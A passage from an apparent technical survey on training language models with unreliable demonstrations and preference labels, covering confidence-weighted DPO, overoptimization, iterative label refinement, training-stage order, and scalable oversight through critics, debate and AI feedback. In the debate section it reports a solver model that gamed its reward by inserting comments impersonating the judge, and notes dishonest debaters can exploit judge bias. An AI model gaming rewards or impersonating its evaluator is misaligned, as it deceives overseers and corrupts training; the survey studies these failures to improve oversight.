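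The small model agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time. By that measure, the human labels were still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall. Most of the disagreements were on near-ties. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge the same pair ten times, its answers were much less consistent on pairs where the small model and the human annotators disagreed. Errors on near-ties do almost no harm because either answer is acceptable, which is not true of the payment programs.

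Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the small model had contradicted the human annotators. The result suggests that the test is not very sensitive to label quality.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with people | Reward | Gain over the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the small model's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only those that matched people's | 100% | 4.78 | 2.56 |
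| Only those that contradicted people's | 0% | 4.01 | 1.79 |

Training on labels that contradicted people every time still produced about two thirds of the gain. The model had been pretrained but not fine-tuned beforehand, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to write answers like those in the dataset. If so, only a small part of the score depended on which answer the label favoured.

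Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, make use of the small model's confidence. Their small model gives each answer a score $s$, and they multiply the loss on each pair by

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}})-0.5\big)$$

The weight is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. The small models agreed with the human labels on about 65% of pairs. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the trained student's answer higher than that of a fine-tuned model without preference training. The figures below are averages over three datasets, with DPO as the training method.

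| Annotator → student | Human labels | Small model's labels | With confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M → OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

Weighting also worked better than keeping only the most confident labels. It averaged 72.3% over six comparisons with smaller students, while keeping the top 30% of labels averaged 68.5%. The best cutoff varied between datasets, and weighting avoids having to choose one.

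In the paper's most striking result, a student trained with 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for one trained with all of them. Each score came from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance. The students also started from different fine-tuned models, because each model had learned from the answers its own annotator preferred. With 30% of the human labels, the method beat full human labelling in seven of eight comparisons, which is stronger evidence that it can save annotation work.

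Confidence weights do not protect against systematic error, because a small model trained on human comparisons is confident wherever people's choices are predictable. In the earlier example, a small model that learned the annotators' frequencies would be 95% confident in the right order on easy pairs and 80% confident in the wrong order on hard ones. It would label every easy pair correctly, with a weight of 0.9, and every hard pair wrongly, with a weight of 0.6. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate would see it fall from 12.5% in the human labels to 10%, or 6.9% after weighting, but the error rate on hard pairs would rise from 80% to 100%.

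## Why the order of the training stages matters when labels are unreliable

Every method in the last section starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. If the demonstrations were flawed, that model is flawed too, and its errors are harder to correct in preference training because the KL penalty penalizes moving away from it.

The exact solution of the preference objective gives the strength of this anchor. For a sound payment program $y_s$ and a leaky one $y_\ell$,

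$$\frac{P^*(y_s)}{P^*(y_\ell)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_\ell)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_s)-r(y_\ell)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose 95% of the demonstrations for some kind of program contain a leak, so the fine-tuned model writes a sound program only 5% of the time. Suppose also that the reward is correct and scores sound programs one point higher than leaky ones. At β = 1, preference training raises the share of sound programs to 12.5%. Raising it to 95% requires lowering β to about 0.17.

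A β that small lets a wrong reward change the model just as much as a right one. On another kind of request, the fine-tuned model may write sound programs 95% of the time, but annotators prefer the leaky ones, so the reward gives those the extra point. Training then cuts the share of sound programs to 5% at β = 0.17, but only to 87.5% at β = 1.

SFT also limits what annotators can compare, because the two answers usually come from the fine-tuned model. If that model writes a program without leaks once in a thousand attempts, only about 0.2% of pairs will contain one program that leaks and one that doesn't, so even a perfect annotator can teach the model very little about leaks.

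### Overoptimization

A language model can write many different answers to a prompt, and training favours those with the highest reward. Some of these answers are good, but others score highly because of errors in the reward model. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a quirk that the reward model scores far too high. A developer who generates four programs and keeps the top scorer will pick one with the quirk 0.4% of the time. If the developer generates 1,000 programs instead, this rises to 63%.

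Overoptimization is the stage of training when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes how Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against the imitations, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and later fell.

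DPO has no separate reward model, but work from 2024 found the same rise and fall in quality for DPO and its relatives. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes DPO's implicit reward drifting away from what people want as the model moves further from its reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead credits DPO with avoiding over-optimization because it has no separate reward model, and DPO beat reinforcement learning against a reward model in that paper's tests.

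Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A developer with $M$ comparisons lets the model move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point. The gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

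The smaller of $K$ and $\log(pM)$ sets the limit on the gain. If $K$ is below $\log(pM)$, the developer misses some of the possible gain. If $K$ is above it, further movement cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. The limit then grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

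To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak true reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the fitted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The pattern held when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was a little looser.

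That noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the test did not cover errors that most annotators share, such as a preference for tidy comments. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one.

### When both stages use bad labels

Ye and colleagues tested the standard order with unreliable labels in both stages. They simulated weak annotators with small models in four settings and used people working in a hurry as the annotators in a fifth.

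| Task | Annotator → student | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Gemma 2B → Mistral 7B | Correct final answer |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 70B | Correct final answer |
| BIRD, database queries | Gemma 2B → Llama 3 70B | Correct result when the query runs |
| SaferPaca, general instructions and refusals of unsafe ones | Gemma 2B → Mistral 7B | GPT-4o's preference over a reference answer |
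| Alpaca, general instructions | Hurried workers → Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o's preference over a reference answer |

In the simulated settings, one copy of the small model learned from correct demonstrations and then wrote flawed ones for new prompts. Another copy learned to compare answers by training on pairs, each containing a correct demonstration and a worse answer that the first copy had written earlier in its training.

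SFT on the flawed demonstrations produced a student better than its supervisor in all four settings. But the student also learned to imitate errors, and SFT on correct demonstrations gave much better results. This left plenty of room for DPO to improve the student.

In each round of DPO, the student wrote three pairs of answers per prompt, and the small model compared the answers in each pair. Ye and colleagues kept only the 15% of comparisons about which the small model was most confident. After one round, the 7B student's accuracy on GSM8K was 36% with this filter and 32% without it. Even with the filter, several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement over SFT, and sometimes made the student worse.

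To find the cause, they replaced the small model's comparisons with correct ones. DPO then improved the same flawed student, so bad demonstrations alone do not make DPO fail. They also varied β over roughly three orders of magnitude. Smaller values worked better with correct comparisons. With the small model's comparisons, small values made the student worse, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it. Results with an equal mixture of correct comparisons and the small model's comparisons fell in between.

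These results show that a developer cannot choose a β that suits both bad demonstrations and bad comparisons. A model trained on bad demonstrations needs a large correction, which requires a small β, but bad comparisons call for a large β, which prevents a large correction. The robust losses designed for random flips did not resolve this conflict. After four rounds, the conservative version ended at 35.3% and the robust one at 33.9%.

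### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to spend the comparisons on the demonstrations instead of on the model. Each round of iterative label refinement has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves at random.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
4. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
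5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset. If more lost, replace those for which the annotator was most confident in the new answer.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in demonstrations it trained on, but is more likely to do better than the annotator on prompts it has not seen. In the simulations, the annotator compared only answers that differed enough from the demonstration, for instance by reaching another result.

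The last step trains the new model starting from the pretrained one, with no KL penalty to keep it near the earlier student. Ye and colleagues found that one round of refinement moved the model much further from the first SFT model than a round of DPO did. Refinement requires extra training, since each round takes two half-sized runs and one full one.

They write that the demonstrations will improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations they might replace. Suppose that 40% of the demonstrations and 50% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. Only the new answer is correct in 30% of pairs, and only the old one in 20%. An annotator who chooses correctly 70% of the time will replace a wrong answer with a correct one in 21% of the dataset and a correct answer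 with a wrong one in 6%, a net gain of 15 points before the limit applies. But if only 20% of new answers are correct, only the new answer is correct in 12% of pairs and only the old one in 32%, so the annotator must choose correctly about 73% of the time to break even. The annotator's margin above the break-even rate therefore shrinks if the demonstrations improve faster than the model's answers.

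Refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Ye and colleagues give exact accuracies for the 7B student on GSM8K:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on answers from two half-data models | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO on pairs of demonstration and new answer | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

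The methods in the middle two rows use parts of the refinement procedure (cross-labelling and the choice of pairs) but still use the labels for DPO. They hardly help, which suggests that the benefit comes from revising the data and retraining.

Another control replaced 15% of the demonstrations each round without asking the annotator. Performance fell on every task, which suggests that the annotator's comparisons were useful even though they were unreliable. The drop occurred even though SFT models tend to be more accurate on new prompts than their training data is. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause may be model collapse, a loss of quality that others have observed when models train on uncurated model output. The exact limit on replacements mattered less, though 5% made progress too slow and 20 or 30% made it less stable.

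In the study with hurried people, workers made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, with the limit at 10%. Refinement improved the model quickly. DPO with a small β improved the model at first and then stalled, while DPO with a large β improved it slowly. On over 20% of questions in each round, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer beat the human one. They chose the model's answers less often in the second round, either because the answers had become harder to judge or because they were not consistently better.

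The study is a limited guide to superalignment because Ye and colleagues tested DPO but not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and because the hurried workers could still compare everyday answers fairly well. Many of the "correct" demonstrations in the database experiments were also probably wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports errors in 62% of 600 BIRD training items checked by hand. GSM8K does not have this problem, and the result there was the same.

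Refinement does not protect against a systematic error in the comparisons. Annotators who prefer tidy but leaky programs will replace sound demonstrations with leaky ones, and the confidence rule may put those replacements first.

Related methods now revise labels during reinforcement learning. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes one called TraPO, which starts from a small set of correctly labelled examples. It then adds unlabelled examples if their provisional labels change in a similar way during training.

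### Reinforcement learning with little or no fine-tuning

If bad demonstrations create a bad anchor, a developer might skip them and go straight to reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during pretraining. From each checkpoint, they ran reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise.

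After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the standard order, although the model had never seen a worked solution. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the published figures omit them. Reinforcement learning alone was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining closed the gap with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model four times as large gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small one.

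Bansal and colleagues also measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This share rose when reinforcement learning came straight after pretraining, but fell slightly when it followed SFT. So in the standard order, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. SFT also lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them about the same.

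All these rewards were correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when rewards are scarce or wrong. In one setting, the model had only eight training problems. In another, its own most frequent wrong answer replaced the correct one on up to 90% of problems. In the third, the model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, whereas Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. The Llama models reached the maximum reward sooner but often gave reasoning that did not support their answers, which suggests they were memorizing.

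Rahman and colleagues then tried to rescue a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full worked reasoning or just the final solution. They first pretrained some copies on an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematics.

| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
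| Worked reasoning | Modest gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Extra pretraining, solutions only | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, worked reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

The paper concludes that SFT on worked reasoning is necessary for this model and that extra pretraining amplifies its effect. The results in the first two settings fit that conclusion. With 70% wrong answers, however, nothing worked without the extra pretraining, so pretraining looks like the more basic requirement in that setting. The worked reasoning came only from solutions with correct final answers, so the experiment shows that good demonstrations can protect a model from bad rewards, but it does not test whether flawed demonstrations would do the same.

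Zhu and Kang give a reason to be cautious about reports that models tolerate wrong rewards. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in a widely used dataset were right. They removed these and trained a Qwen model on only the wrong answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 9% lower than with correct answers. A model trained on wrong rewards can therefore improve by learning only the expected format. Training on BIRD's original labels, which contain natural human errors, gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

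*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple condition for when a noisy reward is still useful. Let $J$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the paper's mathematical model, reinforcement learning eliminates wrong answers if $J$ is positive, and noise mostly slows this down. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. For example, $J$ is 0.6 for a judge who accepts 90% of sound programs and 30% of leaky ones, but −0.2 for a judge who accepts 60% of sound programs and 80% of leaky ones. With the second judge, more training increases the share of wrong answers. $J$ is worth calculating separately for each kind of task, since a good average can hide a negative value on the hard tasks.

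In *ACLArena* (2026), models that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning on search tasks produced fewer validly formatted actions and more answers that ran past the length limit. A short round of SFT can teach the format, and its demonstrations don't have to be good solutions to hard problems.

More SFT does not always prepare a model better for reinforcement learning, either. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the models with the best scores after SFT could perform much worse than initially weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the difference between the demonstrations and the answers the model would write, and it reweights the SFT loss to compensate.

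### Training on both losses at once

Another option is to combine the stages. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that training on one objective and then the other is suboptimal, because the model forgets part of the first while learning the second. In the paper's toy example, some parameter values are best for both objectives, but sequential training moves back and forth between the objectives without reaching those values.

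The simplest combination adds an SFT loss on the preferred answer to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results on a chatbot benchmark at 0.03, so a small weight on the added term was enough. This term keeps the preferred answer probable. DPO alone does not guarantee that, because it can widen the margin between the two answers while making both less likely.

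The added term gives labeling errors another way to affect the model. If 30% of labels are flipped, 30% of the answers it trains the model to copy are the worse ones in their pairs. The method also keeps the reference model, so it does not resolve the dilemma over β.

Bansal and colleagues combined SFT and reinforcement learning in each training step by averaging an update computed from demonstrations with one computed from rewards. Among methods that used one demonstration per problem, this gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, and it preserved general abilities. But accuracy on a single attempt was lower than with either method alone. They also cite a warning from Limozin and colleagues (2026) that several mixed methods had looked good only against badly implemented SFT, and that the standard order of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, done properly, could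 match or beat them. None of these comparisons used unreliable demonstrations, so the case for joint training in superalignment is still mostly theoretical.

### An added stage before fine-tuning

A developer can also add a stage between pretraining and SFT, called midtraining, to give the model better habits before it trains on the flawed labels. For ordinary abilities, the benefit can last at least into the start of reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model midtrained on 100 billion tokens solved 63.2% of a set of software problems after SFT, compared with 61.2% without midtraining. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%, though this result comes from a single short run.

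The effect of midtraining on a model's values depends on the kind of training that follows. Baines and colleagues repeated their shipping experiment with reinforcement learning in place of SFT, again using tasks in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. Midtraining on the charter had raised the rate of fair choices by 34% when SFT followed it. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the midtrained model differed from a control model by only 8%, and both mostly chose profit. When the midtrained model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the profitable crew.

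The labels in that test were ambiguous rather than wrong, and the test used a different model from the main experiments. Even so, a developer who adds such a stage should retest the model after each later stage.

### Convention or dependency?

The main evidence that the order is a convention comes from Bansal and colleagues, whose small model learned as much from rewards alone as from demonstrations followed by rewards. Large developers do not follow a fixed order either. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek trained R1 with a small round of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on the best answers from the resulting model, then reinforcement learning again. The second round of SFT resembles iterative label refinement in that the model's better answers become new demonstrations.

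The evidence that later training stages depend on earlier ones comes from models that failed. Llama learned almost nothing from weak rewards until it had the right pretraining and worked examples, and reinforcement learning on search tasks broke down without a format to build on. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so an earlier stage has to make good answers reasonably likely.

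These findings are compatible because they concern models with different starting abilities. A model must first be able to produce a good answer now and then, and either pretraining or SFT can give it that ability. Bansal and colleagues found that a checkpoint's chance of solving a problem in several attempts predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning, so developers can test whether they need SFT without using much compute.

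Unreliable labels strengthen the case for departing from the usual order of training stages, because a poor order can then entrench errors from one stage so that the next cannot remove them. With good labels, a poor order only reduces performance somewhat or wastes some computation.

A developer can choose an order by measuring how accurate both kinds of label are on items with known answers, separately for easy and hard tasks. In the table, "good" means nearly always right, and "weak" means wrong fairly often but right more often than not on every important kind of task.

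| Demonstrations | Comparisons or rewards | Suggested order | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | SFT, then preference training with a fairly small β | Standard practice; Ye and colleagues found refinement unnecessary here |
| Good | Weak | SFT on worked reasoning, then preference training with a large β, stopping when accuracy on known-answer items falls | Rahman and colleagues, for noisy rewards; untested for DPO |
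| Weak | Good | SFT, then label refinement; DPO with a small β also helps | Ye and colleagues, with correct comparisons |
| Weak or missing | A program can check the answers | Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model, after brief SFT on format if needed | Bansal and colleagues, on mathematics with small models |
| Weak | Weak | SFT, then label refinement, retraining from the pretrained model each round | Ye and colleagues, in four simulated settings |
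| Weak | Wrong more often than right on some kind of task | SFT only for that kind of task, until the labels improve | Inferred from *Rate or Fate?* and the arithmetic of refinement |

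## Getting better labels from critics, debate, AI feedback and automatic checks

When annotators are wrong more often than right about some kind of task, changing the loss or the order of the training stages won't help, and the developer has to improve the judgements. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. Some methods give the annotator smaller questions, a model that points out faults, or a debate between two models. Others replace the annotator with a model or a program.

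### Splitting a task into parts people can judge

When a task is too large for one person to check, it can sometimes be split into parts that people can check separately. For example, nobody can read a payment program of several hundred thousand lines in an afternoon, but fifty reviewers could each read one module. The best-known training method that splits tasks this way is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. It builds the training signal for a hard task from solutions to easier subtasks, and repeats this as the model improves.

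The method assumes that correct judgements of the parts add up to a correct judgement of the whole. Suppose each of the fifty reviewers misses a leak 20% of the time and wrongly flags a sound module 2% of the time. A program with one leaky module then gets past all of them 7% of the time. But at least one reviewer also flags something in 64% of sound programs, so someone has to recheck whatever the reviewers flag. A worse problem is a leak that arises from how modules interact. If one module writes card numbers to a log and another copies logs to a public server, each reviewer may correctly report that their module does its job.

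The supporting experiments come mostly from tasks that divide cleanly. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that splitting programs into sub-functions made competition programming problems more efficient to solve. Research tasks divide less well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that some parts will still require hard judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment matters to a safety case. Uncertainty about one part is also correlated with uncertainty about others, which makes the judgements hard to combine. Splitting the task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how far that holds for alignment research.

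*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers an alternative for tasks that do not divide. Each expert sees the whole task but only rules out answers in their own field. A cardiologist who cannot name a rare skin disease can still say that it isn't a heart condition. This is a complementary label, meaning one that names a wrong answer. If there are $K$ possible answers and the expert rules out one of the $K-1$ wrong ones at random, a model with accuracy $A$ will give the ruled-out answer with probability $q=(1-A)/(K-1)$. Its accuracy is therefore

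$$A = 1-(K-1)\,q$$

With five possible answers, a model that gives the ruled-out answer 5% of the time is 80% accurate. A label that only rules out one answer contains less information than a full label, so the standard error of this estimate on 200 items is about six percentage points, compared with three for full labels.

### Critics that point out faults

Before judging an answer, an annotator can read a critic model's list of possible faults in it. This approach relies on a claimed fault being easier to check than to find, as is usually true when the critic points to a memory leak on a specific line of code. McAleese and colleagues' critic helped people find serious faults in answers that earlier annotators had rated flawless.

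*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model act as judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. The baseline had no critic. The paper measured accuracy by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't score well by approving everything.

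| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge mostly summarized the critique without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

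Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of the right ones. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If the judge accepted 20% of the wrong programs instead of 30%, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would fall from 25% to 18%. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

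Critics also invent faults, so a developer needs to filter critiques. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) requires a critique to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. Its annotators critique video captions and have to get the model to produce the final caption from their critiques, so a vague critique fails immediately. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) automates a similar test. A weak model criticizes a strong model's answer, and the strong model revises the answer. The critique enters the training data only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance. This filter depends on knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used directly on tasks where nobody knows it.

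### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. They assumed that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so training models to win would also train them to be truthful.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported experiments in which debaters helped a limited judge classify images more accurately. In 2022 experiments, short debates about long reading passages did not significantly improve accuracy. Later experiments found gains when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. The gains shrank when judges could see the whole text, so part of the benefit may have come from retrieving evidence.

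In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people judge pairs of claims about unfamiliar technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges gave an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

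| Help given to human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, with several judges and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate corrected false beliefs where a single adviser did not. But judges who had read a debate were still wrong about two times in five, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the correction carried over to related claims, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result is no evidence of an effect. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

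Those judges only read debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model, which puts far more pressure on the judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics as both solver and critic, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

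| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the answer checker. Its larger benefit was that the critic kept accuracy near its peak, which matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy fell while reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

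The result depended on a word limit. When critiques could be any length, they grew long, the judge favoured them for their length, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default outcome of debate training. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle fault may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on correct answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Showing the judge two solutions side by side was also meant to help, but it made matters worse because the solver learned to exploit comparisons faster than single verdicts.

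A weaker judge seems to need a different format. When the researchers prevented their judge from reasoning at length, the judge stayed accurate for longer if the solver could reply to the critic. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they tested judging without training. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their differences step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% and lowered those of two stronger judges by about 3%.

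No debate format removes a judge's consistent bias. If the judge believes tidy code is safe, the debater defending a tidy but leaky program has an advantage in every round. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such errors can let a dishonest debater win and that a jury of varied judges may reduce this risk.

### AI feedback from written principles

A developer can also write down what a good answer is and have a model apply the rules. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. As *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, the procedure has two stages:

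1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. It criticizes each answer according to the principles and rewrites it. A pretrained model then learns from the rewritten answers by fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers. Another model sees each pair with one principle, chosen at random, and a multiple-choice question asking which answer fits it better. Its probabilities for A and B become the preference label.

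If the log probabilities are −0.4 for A and −1.6 for B, the label is 77% for A and 23% for B. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human labels.

The method assumes that the model understands the principles and can tell when an answer breaks them. It works well on rare, recognizable violations. In *Reflect* (2026), models checked and revised their answers against a set of principles. In one test on a GPT model, serious violations fell by more than half, but the average score rose by less than 0.01 on a five-point scale, so it barely reflected the improvement.

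*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias", the reverse of human feedback. Swapping noise for bias is a problem for superalignment, where consistent errors do the most harm. Written principles can also conflict. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a constitution asking for helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't specify which takes priority when a request is both useful and dangerous. Training then gives the model a weighting of the two that nobody has written down or approved.

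### A loop of attacker, learner and critic

Huang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a design with three models, which can be versions of the same model. An attacker writes prompts that the learner is likely to fail on, the learner answers, and a critic explains what is wrong with the answer. Human experts judge only a small proportion of cases.

Suppose the attacker asks for a refund function that retries when the bank's server fails to respond and logs every failed attempt. The learner's code works, but it writes full card numbers to the log. The critic identifies the line and suggests storing only the last four digits. The learner revises the code, which gives the developer a preference pair with the revision as the better answer. The attacker earns a reward because the critic rated the first answer poorly, so it writes more prompts about logging. If the learner's revision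 contradicts the critique, the case might go to a security expert. Huang and colleagues do not specify when people should step in.

The attacker is rewarded when the critic rates an answer poorly, so the critic's mistakes misdirect the attacker's search. If the critic doesn't recognize card numbers in a record as a leak, it rates the answer highly and the attacker gets no reward. The attacker then moves on to other topics, and the loop stops exploring the kind of failure the critic misses. If the critic invents faults, the attacker is rewarded for prompts that bring out false criticism.

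Huang and colleagues present the loop as a concept and consider it most feasible in mathematics and programming. Researchers have built parts of it. A system called AutoDetect, with one model listing skills, another writing questions and a third analysing the failures, exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT and Claude with a success rate above 30%. Related methods use simpler loops:

| Method | Source of prompts | What decides which answer is better | Main limit |
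|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, learner and critic | A model searching for weaknesses | A critic's explanation, occasionally a person | Faults the critic can't see |
| Self-rewarding training | The model | The model's own scores, used for DPO | The model's own judgement |
| SPIN, a form of self-play | A fine-tuning dataset | The human answer always counts as better | Quality of the human answers |
| STaR | Questions with known answers | Whether the final answer is correct | Requires known answers |
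| Self-Refine | The user | The model's own feedback, with no training | Improves only the answer at hand |

In SPIN, the model trains with DPO to prefer human demonstrations to answers written by its own earlier version. This training can bring a weak model up to the level of the demonstrations, but it makes a model worse if the model is already better than the people who wrote them.

### Judging better than producing

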